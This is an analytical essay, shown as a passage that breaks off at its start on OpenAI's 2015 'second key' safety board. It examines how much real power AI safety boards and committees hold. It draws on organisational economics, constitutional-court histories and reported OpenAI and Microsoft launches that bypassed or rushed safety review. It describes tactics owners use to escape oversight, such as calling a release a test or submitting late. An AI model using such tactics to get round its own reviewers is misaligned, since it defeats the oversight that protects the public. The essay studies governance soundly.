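# First Decisions and the Lasting Power of AI Safety Bodies

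## What safety authority is, on paper and in practice

AI companies, hospitals and governments have appointed officers and set up boards, committees and agencies to judge whether AI systems are safe to build, release or use. The people who build and sell the systems do not always wait for that judgement. In 2022 Microsoft began testing a new version of its Bing search engine in India, the NZ Herald reported. The test used GPT-4, an unreleased OpenAI model, without approval from the companies' joint safety board, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed by Windows Central in *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception*.

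One worry about such an episode, beyond the early release of a single product, is that the first real conflict between a safety body and the people it is meant to check may determine how much the body can stop from then on. That depends on what it means for a safety body to have power, and the wording of its charter is a poor guide to this.

### Safety bodies and owners

A *safety body* is any board, committee, council, team or officer, inside or attached to an organisation, whose task is to judge whether a system is safe to build, release or use. An *owner* is the person or unit responsible for delivering the product or clinical service, who bears the consequences of a delay. The term does not refer to shareholders. The head of a chatbot product and the chief of a hospital department whose nurses rely on an AI alarm for sepsis are both owners.

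A system's owner and a safety body have different interests. The owner gets the revenue and the credit if the system ships on time, and a delay costs the owner money immediately. The harm that the safety body exists to prevent is uncertain, usually comes later and falls mostly on people outside the organization. Members of a safety body can also be too cautious, because a delay does them little harm and they may be blamed for an accident. They may ask for tests that find nothing while patients or customers go without something useful.

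Competition widens the gap between safety authority on paper and in practice. After OpenAI released ChatGPT, Google announced that it would "recalibrate" the risk it was willing to take, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier recall in *How to design an AI ethics board*. Testing also costs money. Before OpenAI launched GPT-4o in 2024, its testers lined up human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, according to an OpenAI representative in an account carried by the Sun Journal.

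Safety bodies come in five main kinds.

| Kind of body | Who serves on it | Usual power on paper | Usual weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside advisory council | Academics, former officials, campaigners | Advise | Sees what the company chooses to share |
| Internal review board or team | Employees | Require a review, recommend for or against release | Management can dissolve it |
| Committee of the board of directors | Some of the company's directors | Require a review, delay, veto | Part-time, and dependent on management for facts |
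| Responsible officer | One senior employee | Require a review, sometimes delay | Works for the people he or she has to stop |
| Regulator | Public officials | Whatever the statute grants, up to a ban | Far from the technical facts |

A safety body's powers can range from advice to veto. A body that may only *advise* gives an opinion that the owner can ignore. A body that can *require review* makes the owner submit the case before acting, though the owner may still go ahead afterwards. A body that can *delay* may hold up the action for a time or until the owner meets a condition. A *veto* is a formal power to stop or delay an action, so a power to delay is a limited veto. A right to review can also work as a veto if, for example, the review takes six weeks and the owner must act within four.

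A safety body's name is a poor guide to how much authority it has. Meta's Oversight Board sits outside the company, like an advisory council, yet makes binding decisions about content on Facebook and Instagram. The British and American AI safety institutes, both founded in November 2023, began as government evaluators with no statutory power to keep a model off the market. By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were calling for outside safety checks on advanced AI while developing private oversight systems of their own, according to International Business Times UK's *OpenAI and Anthropic Want Outside AI Safety Checks* (2026). An outside checker that the company picks and pays falls somewhere between a regulator and an internal board.

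Binding rights also differ in strength. If a company breaks a contract with its safety body, it will typically owe compensation, but the body cannot count on a court to make the company follow its ruling. Rights attached to a special class of shares or written into the company's charter are easier to enforce.

Schuett and colleagues divide the design of an ethics board into five choices: its responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it decides and whether its decisions bind, and its resources. They describe six possible responsibilities: advising the directors, overseeing releases and publications, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management, interpreting its ethics principles, and giving whistleblowers a contact they can trust. They mention only briefly that a board helping with risk assessments might have the power to stop something. They observe that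 an ethics board usually cannot force the directors to act, so much depends on whether the directors take risk seriously and have someone, such as a chief risk officer, to act on it. They also note that other teams may check less thoroughly if they count on the board to catch mistakes, which could make things worse if the board has time only for a quick look. They give reasons for the options they list but do not measure which boards worked.

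### Who decides when only one side knows the facts

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) distinguish *formal authority*, the right to decide under a charter, policy, contract or law, from *real authority*, actual control over the decision. In their theory, the two differ because of unequal information. Someone with the right to overrule a proposal will still let it through if the proposer knows much more and does not want anything too different.

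Their model has a principal, who holds the formal right, and an agent, who works on the project. There are several possible projects, and at first neither side can tell them apart. Some would turn out so badly that nobody would pick one blind. Each side then spends effort on finding out. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E, and otherwise learns nothing. The agent learns everything with probability e. That leaves these cases:

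- With probability E the principal knows the facts and picks the project she prefers, whatever the agent has proposed.
- With probability (1 − E)e only the agent knows. The agent proposes his own favourite and the principal approves it, because on average it does her more good than doing nothing.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e) neither knows, and nothing goes ahead.

Suppose the principal is a part-time safety committee with the full right to decide on releases, and the agent is a product team. The committee knows enough to decide in 20% of cases, and the team does in 90%. Although the committee has formal authority over every release, the team in effect decides in 0.8 × 0.9 = 72% of cases. The committee decides in 20%, and in the remaining 8% nobody knows enough to proceed.

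The figures are invented, but they illustrate how more staff, more time and a source of facts other than the product team would greatly increase the committee's influence. A stronger charter would change nothing, because the committee already holds every formal right. If the committee knew the facts in half of all cases, the team's share would drop to 0.5 × 0.9 = 45%. It would probably drop further, since in the model the agent puts effort into finding out until the marginal cost of that effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what the agent gains from getting his favourite project. The more often the principal knows enough to overrule him, the less effort he makes. Aghion and Tirole treat this loss of initiative as a drawback of close supervision, and it is a real argument for leaving a good engineering team alone.

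The 72% matters less the more the two sides want the same thing. Let α be the share of its best possible payoff that the committee can expect from the team's favourite project. Ignoring the cost of effort, the committee gets E + (1 − E)eα of what it would get if it always had its way, which is about 85% for α = 0.9 and about 42% for α = 0.3. A committee loses little when it approves a like-minded team's proposals without much scrutiny, so frequent approval is not in itself a sign of failure.

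The committee could ask the team what it knows. Aghion and Tirole model this by letting the agent hand over information that makes the principal's own inquiries easier. Let β be the share of the agent's best payoff that he can expect when the principal chooses. The agent gains from helping only if β is greater than e, so a team that knows the facts 90% of the time would want to brief the committee only if it expected the committee's choices to give it more than 90% of its best payoff. When the decision belongs to the agent, he always benefits from a better-informed principal, who cannot use the knowledge to overrule him. If that carries over to AI companies, a council that can only advise may hear things that a committee with a veto does not, at least when its interests and the team's are far apart, and this is about the best argument for advisory bodies.

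Ordinary working conditions lower E. Aghion and Tirole name overload and urgency among them, and give the example of outside members of a thesis jury, who usually have to accept the thesis if they wait for the finished document before getting involved. OpenAI's staff had nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch, according to sources cited by Fortune (2024). The testers had expected to be short of time. By the company representative's account in the Sun Journal, they rehearsed for some weeks before the model was ready, and they agreed with company leaders that if the tests turned up anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version they had already tested. Rehearsal raises the chance of knowing the facts in time, and the fallback, perhaps more usefully, made it easier for the owner to accept a "no".

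A committee that knows little can have more power than the basic model implies. In that model, an ignorant principal approves everything because even a poorly matched project does her no harm. Aghion and Tirole point out in a footnote that this changes if one of the candidate projects would do damage. If the agent can prove what he knows, the principal can refuse to approve anything until he shows that his proposal is not the damaging one. A safety committee with no facts of its own can therefore still make an owner produce evidence, provided that it rejects proposals by default and can check the evidence.

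### Authority on loan

In that model the principal can always overrule the agent. Few safety bodies have that much power, because somebody above them granted their right to decide and can usually take it back. In *Informal Authority in Organizations*, Baker, Gibbons and Murphy (1999) argue that the right to decide inside a firm stays at the top, and a boss can only lend it by promising not to overturn a subordinate's decisions. No court enforces this promise, so the boss keeps it only while the immediate gain from breaking it is smaller than the later loss from reduced cooperation. Information has the opposite effect here than in the earlier model, because a boss who knows exactly how much the firm will lose from a decision is more tempted to overturn it.

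Aghion and Tirole call a related case contingent delegation. The principal lets the agent act without asking first, and can take back control only at a cost, c. She steps in when the stakes are larger than c and otherwise lets the decision stand. Impeaching a president works this way, and so does taking over a company whose managers have displeased investors.

Now suppose the lender is a chief executive and the borrower is a safety committee. Setting the committee aside would cost the company the equivalent of $50 million in resignations, bad press and lost trust. The chief executive will therefore accept a ruling that costs the company $10 million but not one that costs $200 million. A long run of respected rulings on small matters is weak evidence about what will happen on a large one. An *anchor* is something outside the owner's control, such as a statute or a contract with a public authority,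 that raises c by making a body's power more costly to remove.

Authority requires more than information and the lender's patience, because other people have to accept the decisions. Under Herbert Simon's 1951 definition, which Aghion and Tirole quote, a boss has authority only if the worker permits the boss to choose what the worker does, within a limited "area of acceptance". OpenAI's directors went beyond that area in November 2023, when they dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. They had the right to do so, but too few of the people affected were willing to accept the decision. Employees revolted, Altman was back within days, and the company remade its board, as Fortune (2024) recounts.

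### Structures kept for show

The discussion so far has assumed that somebody wants the safety body to decide things. In *Institutionalized Organizations* (1977), the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan questioned that assumption for organisations in general. They argued that organisations often adopt offices, committees and procedures because outsiders expect them to. These structures bring legitimacy, and with it money and support, whether or not they improve the work. They may even hinder the work, so managers practise what Meyer and Rowan called decoupling: they keep the structures in place, let daily practice go on as before and avoid inspections that would reveal the difference.

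Schuett and colleagues use the term "ethics washing" for the related practice of publishing ethics principles mainly as a public relations tool. A board can serve the same purpose without its members knowing. But a structure created for show may become more than that, since employees may take its stated role seriously and outsiders may hold the company to it.

A committee kept for show can have the same charter as one that only lacks information, or one whose authority can be withdrawn, and all three will approve the same routine cases. The differences appear when a ruling would hurt the owner's interests. If a committee loses its first such conflict, the defeat may have weakened it, or may only have revealed a weakness that was there when the company announced the committee.

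### What counts as a conflict

The *first contested decision* is the first case in which a safety body and an owner want different things and one of them has to give up something it wanted. Suppose a review board asks for two more weeks of testing, and the product team agrees because it was waiting for a translation anyway. Nothing was contested, so nobody has learned how the board would fare in a dispute. A board may also approve a dozen harmless releases before its first contested decision. A harder case is one in which a board member dislikes a launch but keeps quiet, expecting to lose. The board and the owner wanted different things and the board gave up what it wanted, so the case fits the definition, though it will hardly ever appear in the minutes.

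Owners can get past a safety body in two ways. *Bypass* means going ahead without submitting the case to it, and *override* means going ahead after it has objected. An owner who sends the file the night before a launch has formally submitted the case but left no time for an objection, so this is effectively a bypass. Ignoring an advisory council's objection is an override even though it breaks no rule. A bypassed body may not know there was anything to object to, whereas an overridden body has at least given its reasons to the people who went ahead, and someone may remember those reasons if things go wrong.

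A *precedent* is a past decision that people treat as a reason to decide later cases the same way. Repetition alone does not make one. Suppose a company launches over its council's objections in March and does so again in October. If this happened only because the same executive wanted both launches just as much, the March decision did not affect the October one. March was a precedent if someone argued in October that the council's objection had not delayed the launch last time, and colleagues found that persuasive. The two cases look the same from outside, and much of the disagreement about early defeats is over which one occurred.

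*Durability* is how far a body's real authority, rather than its name or office, survives new leaders, reorganisation, commercial pressure and its own defeats. In October 2024 Miles Brundage, who led OpenAI's AGI (artificial general intelligence) Readiness team, said that the team was disbanding and its staff would move to other teams, Fortune reported. He did not specify where most of them would go, so any influence they had over launches may have moved with them or ended with the team.

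### What an outsider can see

Real authority leaves evidence, though most of it needs careful interpretation. The dates when the body received a case, when it ruled and when the product first reached the public are a good place to start. Microsoft has stated that it and OpenAI set up the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, that agreed capability thresholds trigger a review before a model's first release, and that several models, including GPT-4, went through it. This is decent evidence that the board had a formal role and carried out reviews. It is consistent with the reported test in India, because a board can review a model thoroughly after some members of the public have already used it.

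Better evidence of authority is a release that the company delayed, changed or dropped, at a visible loss, after the body objected. The NZ Herald reported that to Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, the company's safety protocols, including the joint board, rarely seemed to slow anything down. This is one man's impression, and he was far more worried about AI than most people, putting the chance that it would destroy or catastrophically harm humanity at 70%. Counting refusals can also mislead, because owners who expect a "no" may fix the problem before they submit the case, or never submit it. A feared board and an idle one can therefore both go years without a veto. Records of features dropped or safeguards added shortly before review would help to tell them apart, but companies seldom publish these.

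Resources are easier to check. An outsider can often find out how many staff a body has, how much time its members give it, whether it can run or commission its own tests, and who appoints, pays and dismisses the members. The ethics board of Axon, the company that makes Taser stun weapons, held two official meetings a year, with other contact as needed. Members on that schedule probably could not know the facts of most product decisions unless the company made a special effort to tell them.

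How the company and the board's members respond to a bypass is also informative. The company may admit it and change its procedure, or carry on as though nothing had happened. Members may resign in public, as nine of the eleven on Axon's board did after the company announced a plan for Taser-equipped drones in schools without consulting them. Schuett and colleagues list this case among the failures of such boards. A mass resignation is strong evidence that the members no longer believed they could change the company's course from inside, but much weaker evidence about whether they ever could have.

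## The argument that first decisions fix later power

The claim that first decisions fix later power requires an early defeat to weaken a safety body, and not merely to reveal that it was weak already. It rests on five premises:

1. Nobody knows at the start how much real authority a new safety body has.
2. The first contested decision shows owners whether the leaders will back it.
3. Owners then change what they submit to the body, and when.
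4. Those changes make more changes of the same kind likely.
5. Undoing them later costs more than preventing them would have cost.

All five are plausible as tendencies, but for the first decision to *fix* anything they would have to hold quite strongly, and together.

### 1. Nobody knows how strong a new body is

Owners cannot tell from a new safety body's charter how the chief executive will respond to a ruling that costs money, and the chief executive may not know either. New courts face the same uncertainty. Russia created a Constitutional Court with very broad powers in 1991, and the Court's first decision struck down a decree by President Boris Yeltsin. *The Role of Constitutional Courts in the Establishment and Maintenance of Democratic Systems of Government* (Epstein, Knight and Shvetsova, 2001) reports that Yeltsin was unsure how to react and complied only after some coaxing by the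 Court's chair. When the Russian judges asked their American counterparts how they got their decisions obeyed, the Americans did not understand the question.

The obvious objection is that insiders often do know. Product managers can see whether the chief executive reads the committee's papers and whether anyone ambitious wants to serve on it. If they are already certain, they learn nothing from the first decision. The theory of reputation supports this objection. Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, define a reputation as others' beliefs about someone's unknown characteristics, which they use to predict what that person will do. They study an established firm that may start price wars against newcomers, and point out that if the newcomers have no doubt about the firm's motives, its past behaviour should not affect what they expect next.

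But even slight doubt is enough, because in the same model the chance that a price war scares off later newcomers does not approach zero as the doubt does. The premise therefore fails only for bodies that everyone has already made up their minds about, such as a committee that the whole company knows is for show.

### 2. The first contested decision shows whether leaders will back it

*Reputation and Imperfect Information* (Kreps and Wilson, 1982) gives the best-known account of how one conflict affects the next. It begins with a puzzle from the economist Reinhard Selten about a chain store that faces a series of possible rivals, one in each town. If a rival opens, the store can share the market or start a price war that hurts both sides. In the last town, the store has no later rivals to frighten, so it will share, and the last rival, knowing this, will open. A price war in the town before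 would therefore deter nobody, and the same reasoning runs back to the first town. A fully rational store therefore never fights, even though it seems sensible to fight the early rivals in order to frighten the later ones.

In Kreps and Wilson's version, the rivals think there is a small chance that the store enjoys price wars. An ordinary store, which loses money in every war, now has a reason to behave as though it enjoyed them, because sharing even one market would reveal that it doesn't. Suppose the rivals put that chance at 10%, and each of them would gain as much from sharing a market as it would lose in a war. If 20 rivals decide in turn, the first 17 stay out, and nobody learns anything about the store from those markets. If the store shares a market, the rivals conclude that it is ordinary, and nothing it does later changes their minds.

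In this analogy, the chief executive is the store and the owners are the rivals. An owner who goes round the safety body is like a rival opening a shop, and a chief executive who stops the launch and accepts the loss is like a store starting a price war. Owners can then learn a lot from a single surrender. They learn less from support than it seems, because a chief executive who cares little about safety still has a reason to give it early on, while many owners are watching, and to withdraw it when few launches remain. Milgrom and Roberts find that a reputation is worth more, and justifies larger sacrifices, the more often its holder can use it. By that logic, a chief executive has more reason to back a committee at a company that releases a model every two months than at one that releases a model every three years.

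Companies are messier than chain stores. A chief executive who values the safety body may still override it because it got the facts wrong, or because the delay would have hurt customers. One override is therefore not proof that the chief executive doesn't support the body, but it can greatly reduce owners' confidence that they do. Suppose owners think it 50% likely that the chief executive is a *backer*, meaning someone who supports the safety body in 90% of costly conflicts. A non-backer supports it in 30%. If the chief executive supports the body in its first costly conflict, the owners' belief rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.15) = 75%. If the chief executive overrides it, the belief falls to 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.35) = 12.5%.

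| What owners have seen | Their belief that the chief executive is a backer |
|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 50% |
| One costly support | 75% |
| One costly override | 12.5% |
| One costly override, then one costly support | 30% |
| One costly override, then two costly supports | 56% |
| One cheap support | 51% |
| One cheap override | 33% |

The last two rows concern conflicts in which the company would give up almost nothing by yielding. A backer supports the body in 95% of these and a non-backer in 90%. Winning one barely changes anyone's mind, since nearly every chief executive would have given way. It would take about twenty such wins to change minds as much as one win in a conflict where the company had to give up a lot. Losing a small conflict does real harm, though, so a new body has little to gain from small fights it might lose.

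All these figures are invented. An override changes the belief much more than a support does because of the assumption that backers rarely override the body. If they overrode it in 30% of costly conflicts, one override would cut the belief only to 30%.

### 3. Owners change what they submit

Owners end up with the same belief, 30%, whether a support comes before an override or after it. Order matters because owners act between decisions. Suppose they stop submitting cases whenever their belief is below 50%. If a body loses its first costly conflict, their belief falls to 12.5% and stays there, because the two supports needed to raise it above 50% can come only from cases that nobody submits. If the body wins twice and then loses, their belief is 56% and they keep submitting cases. A defeat can therefore trap a body that has not yet built up enough of a record, even if it is not the first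 decision, since a body that wins once and then loses is stuck as well. Even a chief executive who is a genuine backer has a 19% chance of trapping the body in this way within its first two costly conflicts (10% in the first, and 0.9 × 10% = 9% in the second).

Many owners, however, cannot choose what to submit. A hospital's purchasing office may refuse to pay for software that a committee has not approved, whatever the department head thinks of the committee. Where somebody other than the owner decides whether a system can be used, the premise that owners choose what to submit is weak, and most of the argument fails. Elsewhere, owners keep considerable discretion even when submission is mandatory. For example, they can describe a release as a test or leave out awkward results.

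A fall in submissions, like a lack of refusals, can occur whether a safety body is strong or weak, because product owners avoid bodies they fear as well as weak ones. The body is strong if owners dropped or repaired the products they did not submit, but not if they launched them anyway.

### 4. The change feeds itself

Political scientists use the term *path dependence* for processes in which early events have lasting effects. Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, prefers a narrower definition, in which each step in one direction makes another step in that direction more likely because the alternatives become less attractive by comparison. He illustrates it with an urn that holds one black ball and one red. Someone draws a ball, puts it back with another of the same colour, and repeats this until the urn is full. The ratio of colours can settle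 at almost any value, and early draws affect it far more than late ones.

The urn also shows that "fix" is too strong a word. If the first ball is black, black ends up as the majority colour three times out of four. That is a large effect for one random draw, but red still ends up in the majority a quarter of the time. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, a black first draw raises the chance of black on the next draw only from 50% to 52%. Early decisions should similarly have less effect on a safety body that inherits a long record from an older institution.

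Once an organisation skips a safety body's review, several things could make it more likely to skip the next one. A body that sees fewer cases knows less about the products when a case does arrive. Its better staff leave for teams with more influence. Product owners plan schedules with no time for review, and new employees learn that skipping it is normal procedure.

The sociologist Diane Vaughan described a related process, the *normalisation of deviance*, in her study of the 1986 loss of the space shuttle Challenger. Engineers found that a part had been damaged in a way the design did not allow for, analysed the damage and judged the risk acceptable, and the shuttle flew again. Its safe return then became a reason to accept similar or somewhat worse damage on the next flight. Each decision looked reasonable beside the one before it, and people could drift a long way from the original standard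 without feeling that they had broken a rule. In the same way, if an owner launches a product after half a review and nothing visibly goes wrong, half a review could become the standard for the next launch.

Reputation works through what owners believe about their leaders, while Vaughan's mechanism, normalisation, works through what everyone, including the leaders and the safety body itself, believes about the danger. Normalisation can therefore weaken a safety body that has the chief executive's full support and has never lost an argument.

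A defeat can also provoke an opposite reaction, as Pierson acknowledges in discussing broader uses of the term. Members may resign, journalists may report the defeat, or legislators may step in, as the US Congress did after the Atomic Energy Commission overrode its own reactor safety advisers in 1956. Someone outside the body has to learn of the defeat and have the means to act, so an override is more likely to provoke a reaction than a bypass. The premise is most convincing for quiet bypasses, because they leave nobody with a grievance to publicise.

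### 5. Reversal costs more later

In *Leadership in Administration* (1957), the sociologist Philip Selznick distinguished routine decisions from critical ones. Critical decisions shape an organisation's character: what it values, whom it recruits and which groups it depends on. They are hard to reverse because people and habits grow up around them. Pierson similarly argues that a path becomes harder to leave the longer one has followed it. A company that wants to restore its safety body after three years of launches without serious review would have to hire testers, rewrite schedules and disappoint the managers who built their careers on speed.

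A chief executive can restore a body's formal authority with a one-page memo, and a new chief executive can do so on the first day. But owners at 12.5% have seen the body lose, and a memo doesn't change that. They will probably wait to see it win something expensive and, judging by the example, to see it do so twice.

A change of leader is a more serious difficulty. Owners' beliefs in the example are about one person, so when that person leaves, the belief may return to about 50% and the old defeat may no longer have much effect. Early victories can lose their effect in the same way. According to Pinnell, Hungary's first constitutional court was independent and widely respected, but most of its original judges had finished their terms by the late 1990s, and their successors were much less inclined to rule against the state.

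### Two new courts

New constitutional courts are a useful test of the argument because they have great formal authority but depend on presidents and parliaments to obey them. The US Supreme Court is the usual example of a court that became powerful through one early decision, *Marbury v. Madison* (1803). Until then it had been a minor institution. World History Encyclopedia's *Marbury v. Madison* reports that the Court decided 63 cases in the twelve years before 1801 and that many supporters of Thomas Jefferson considered it useless.

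In the last days before Jefferson's party took over the presidency and Congress from the Federalists, President John Adams filled a batch of judicial posts with his own supporters. Jefferson refused to hand over some of the commissions, and William Marbury, one of the appointees left waiting, asked the Supreme Court to order delivery. Knight and Epstein (1996), in *On the Struggle for Judicial Supremacy*, recount that while the case was pending, Congress repealed the Federalists' law reorganising the courts and prevented the Supreme Court from meeting for 14 months, and Jefferson asked the House of Representatives to impeach a Federalist judge.

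The chief justice, John Marshall, ruled that Marbury had a right to his commission, but that the Court could not order its delivery because the law empowering it to issue such orders was unconstitutional. The ruling asserted the Court's power to strike down acts of Congress while giving Jefferson no order to disobey. The provision that Marshall struck down was minor, and its loss had little or no practical effect, according to the introduction to a textbook reprint of *Marbury v. Madison*. By the arithmetic above, such an easy win should hardly have changed anyone's view of the Court. Six days later, in *Stuart v. Laird*, the Court upheld the repeal of the Federalists' law, giving Jefferson the result he wanted in the case he cared about.

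Knight and Epstein model the conflict as a game in which Jefferson can try to impeach Marshall, and both men can estimate the chance of success. They assume, on good historical grounds, that both thought success likely. If Jefferson opposed judicial review (the power of courts to strike down laws), the game ends in an attempt to impeach Marshall, whatever Marshall decides about Marbury. If Jefferson did not oppose it, the game follows the actual events, and Marshall saves himself by yielding in *Stuart*. Knight and Epstein conclude that judicial review emerged because it was politically viable at the time, and add that a single encounter does not establish such a norm. They assigned the payoffs themselves and preferred the version that matched a known outcome, so the model is better as a consistent reading of the history than as a test of it. Marshall's behaviour does fit that reading, since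 during the later impeachment of a colleague he was worried enough to suggest letting Congress reverse the Court's decisions.

Others doubt that *Marbury* mattered much. Law & Liberty's *What Did John Marshall Accomplish in Marbury v. Madison?* points out that it was one assertion of judicial review among many, and that Marshall's Court never struck down a Jeffersonian policy. Klarman (2001), in *How Great Were the "Great" Marshall Court Decisions?*, accepts that the Court gained stature in those years but asks how much of this was due to Marshall and how much to luck. The episode is poor evidence that winning an early fight creates power, because Marshall avoided the fight. It is better evidence that a weak body can survive by avoiding an early defeat, and that its stronger successors will quote what it wrote.

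The Russian court took the other course. Epstein and colleagues explain what happened to it using *tolerance intervals*. A president or parliament has a preferred policy and will tolerate a range of rulings around it that are unwelcome but not worth attacking the court over. The range is wider when the issue matters less to the politician, when the judges have ruled clearly and consistently in the area, when the ruling is close to what the public wants, and when the public trusts the court. A ruling inside everyone's range is safe. Over time, safe rulings widen the ranges and unsafe ones narrow them, so this theory also describes a self-reinforcing process.

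Epstein and colleagues estimate that in 1992 and 1993 the Court could not safely rule on the division of power between president and parliament or on disputes between Moscow and the regions, but could safely rule on individual rights. It nevertheless gave most of its attention to the dangerous subjects. Tatarstan ignored one of its rulings in March 1992. In September 1993 Yeltsin dissolved parliament, and within hours the Court held that this was a ground for removing him. He suspended the Court on 7 October. It began work again in March 1995 under a new law, with more judges and a very different caseload.

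| Subject of the decision | 1992–93 | 1995–96 |
|---|---|---|
| President against parliament | 9 | 4 |
| Centre against regions | 9 | 6 |
| Individual rights | 11 | 24 |
| Total | 29 | 34 |

The revived Court fared better. In 1998 Yeltsin said he had to comply with a ruling he disliked. At least some of its caution was deliberate. One judge recalled refusing a petition about the rules for the December 1995 election because the Court "should not be itching for a political fight".

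The Russian court's win in its first contested decision is the hardest fact in this history to reconcile with the claim that first decisions fix later power. The president backed down over a decree he had wanted, but he closed the Court less than two years later. On the simplest reading of the claim, the closure should not have happened. The Court's later recovery is also hard to explain this way, because it was working again within two years of about the worst defeat possible.

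Epstein and colleagues credit the recovery largely to the judges' choice of cases, but several other things had changed by 1995. A new constitution had settled most of the quarrel between president and parliament, mainly in the president's favour. Yeltsin's reform had added judges closer to him. The Court could no longer take up cases on its own initiative. Public trust, which careful rulings were supposed to build, seems to have stayed about the same. In January 1993, 10% of Russians generally trusted the Court, and surveys later in the decade found little change. The estimates of the tolerance intervals are also based partly on the clashes they are meant to explain.

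A court can also survive without having much power. When Communist members of parliament challenged the decrees that began the war in Chechnya, the revived Court avoided some of the issues and generally ruled for the president.

### Whether to pick a fight early

Kreps and Wilson's model implies that a chain store should fight early, but Epstein and colleagues advise courts against doing so. The advice differs because the store pays for its own fights, while a court or safety body fights at someone else's expense. When a safety committee blocks a launch, the company bears the cost. The chief executive decides whether to keep bearing it, so the reputation at stake is mostly the chief executive's.

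An early conflict is therefore useful if a leader who truly supports the committee would accept its ruling and an indifferent leader would refuse it. If setting the committee aside would cost the company $50 million, as in the earlier example, a ruling that costs $30 million would probably stand, and owners would notice. Nobody on the committee knows these figures, so choosing the right conflict takes political judgement that safety experts may not have.

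Who the opponent is also matters. In Kreps and Wilson's second model, the rival has repeated chances to enter and a reputation of its own, so both sides may keep fighting at a loss, each hoping the other will give in. A product head with a launch every quarter is in the rival's position and will resist harder than a manager with a single product.

Waiting is also risky. If a body takes only safe cases, neither it nor anyone else finds out whether it has any backing. Its first serious conflict still lies ahead, and the owner may choose when it happens. A few early wins do not remove this risk. Axon followed its ethics board's advice at first, but later announced the Taser drones without consulting the board.

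### The rival view: common causes

On the rival view, the conditions a safety body starts with shape both the outcome of its first contested decision and its later power. A body with a powerful sponsor, a decent budget and an employer under little competitive pressure tends to win its first conflict and to be influential five years later. A body with an indifferent sponsor and two part-time staff, whose employer faces a competitor about to release a similar product, loses early and keeps losing. The first result predicts the later ones, but reversing it without changing those conditions would leave the body's later power about the same.

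Each of the three causes can work without precedent. Sponsors' reasons for creating a body can lapse. Thorson (2004), in *Why politicians want constitutional courts*, notes that politicians in new democracies promote independent courts to improve their democratic credentials with the public. A company may likewise want a safety board while it is courting regulators and lose interest once the regulators have gone away. Whether a body knows enough to object depends on its funding. Competition makes every delay more damaging to the company, in the first conflict and the tenth alike, so a chief executive whose views never changed could override the body both times for the same reason. Knight and Epstein explain judicial review in a similar way, arguing that it was viable in the politics of 1803.

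The worked example can show how much of the pattern the rival view might explain. If owners submitted every case whatever happened before, the first decision would have no effect. A body that won its first costly conflict would still win its next one 75% of the time, and a body that lost would win its next only 37.5% of the time, because winners more often have a backer in charge. If owners instead stopped submitting cases after a defeat, the losing body's figure would drop to zero and the gap would double from 37.5 points to 75. The first decision would then account for only half of the gap. These proportions depend on invented numbers, but some of the correlation would exist even if first decisions had no effect, so the correlation alone cannot show that they fix later power.

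The rival view also has a weakness, because it assumes that the first decision does not affect sponsorship. A chief executive who overrides the safety body once and suffers no resignations or bad press has learned that overriding it has few consequences, and may value it less. A finance director may cut the budget of a committee that has just lost. In both cases the early defeat has changed the supposed common cause. Comparisons between bodies are therefore better based on the sponsor, money and competition that each had before its first conflict. Adjusting for what came afterwards would hide part of the first decision's effect.

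### Quiet victories

Outsiders hear far more often about a safety body's defeats, which come to light through resignations, leaks and lawsuits, than about its successes. If owners fix a product in advance, there is no dispute to report, and when the body wins an argument, neither side has much reason to tell a journalist. Kreps and Wilson's store is an extreme example, since its reputation is most effective in the towns where no rival tries to enter the market.

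Early defeats look more decisive than they are because collapses make news and recoveries often don't. Suppose 50 safety bodies all lose their first contested decision, and half recover while half collapse, so the defeat did not determine the outcome. If outsiders hear of 20 of the 25 collapses but only 5 of the 25 recoveries, 80% of the early losers they know about will have collapsed. Writers add to the distortion when they start from a collapse and search the organisation's history for a turning point, since most organisations had an early quarrel of some kind.

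The Russian figures have a similar gap. Before its suspension, the Court received about 30,000 petitions, and its staff passed 600 to the judges. Afterwards it received about 40,000, and the judges considered 1,500. Epstein and colleagues concede that a full test would need data on all the petitions, including those the judges turned away. Without that data, it is hard to tell which issues the judges avoided and which ones people stopped bringing to them.

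### Where the two views disagree

Both views predict that bodies which lose early will, on average, be weaker later, so finding that pattern in company after company would not help to choose between them. They disagree about the following:

1. *An early defeat with nothing else changed.* Suppose the sponsor, budget and competitive pressure stay the same after an override. If first decisions matter, owners should begin to submit fewer cases, or submit them later and with less in them. If common causes explain everything, submissions should continue much as before.
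2. *A new sponsor.* When a committed chief executive replaces an indifferent one, or the reverse, the common-cause view predicts that the body's power will soon follow. If early decisions have lasting effects of their own, owners should keep to their old habits for a while, at least until the new leader has taken the body's side, or refused to, in a case that costs something.
3. *An early result that turned on luck.* Sometimes a body wins or loses because an executive was travelling, a document leaked or a deadline slipped. Such accidents reveal little about the body's underlying support. Later power should follow the accidental result if first decisions matter, and should not if they are only symptoms.
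4. *Owners who had no part in the first conflict.* If the early decision became a precedent, people in other departments should mention it in later disputes and change their own plans because of it. On the common-cause view they have no need of it, and each dispute should turn on what a delay would cost that particular owner.

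## Jurisdiction: OpenAI launches that skipped the safety board

A safety body's first conflict is often over its *jurisdiction*, the set of cases it has a right to judge. The limits of that set are seldom clear. If a rule requires review of new models before release, a product team can call the release a test or the model an update. The team then only has to show that the rule doesn't cover the product, which is usually easier than showing that the product is safe.

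Owners who bypass a safety body, rather than override it, also have no objection to answer. They can say later, perhaps truthfully, that they misread the rule. Courts and arbitration panels can usually decide for themselves whether a case belongs before them. A company's safety board is much weaker if the owner or the company's lawyers decide which cases it reviews.

OpenAI is an unusually well-documented example because its former executives and directors testified under oath in a lawsuit. Elon Musk, who co-founded the company and paid for much of its early work, sued OpenAI, Altman, and the company's president, Greg Brockman, accusing them of turning a charity into a business to enrich themselves. The case went to trial in Oakland, California, in the spring of 2026.

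### A second key

The idea of a safety body with a veto goes back to the planning of OpenAI. In an October 2015 email, one of the trial exhibits described by The Verge (2026), Altman suggested that he and Musk be the first two members of a "Safety Board", with perhaps three more to follow. He called the board the "second key" for releases.

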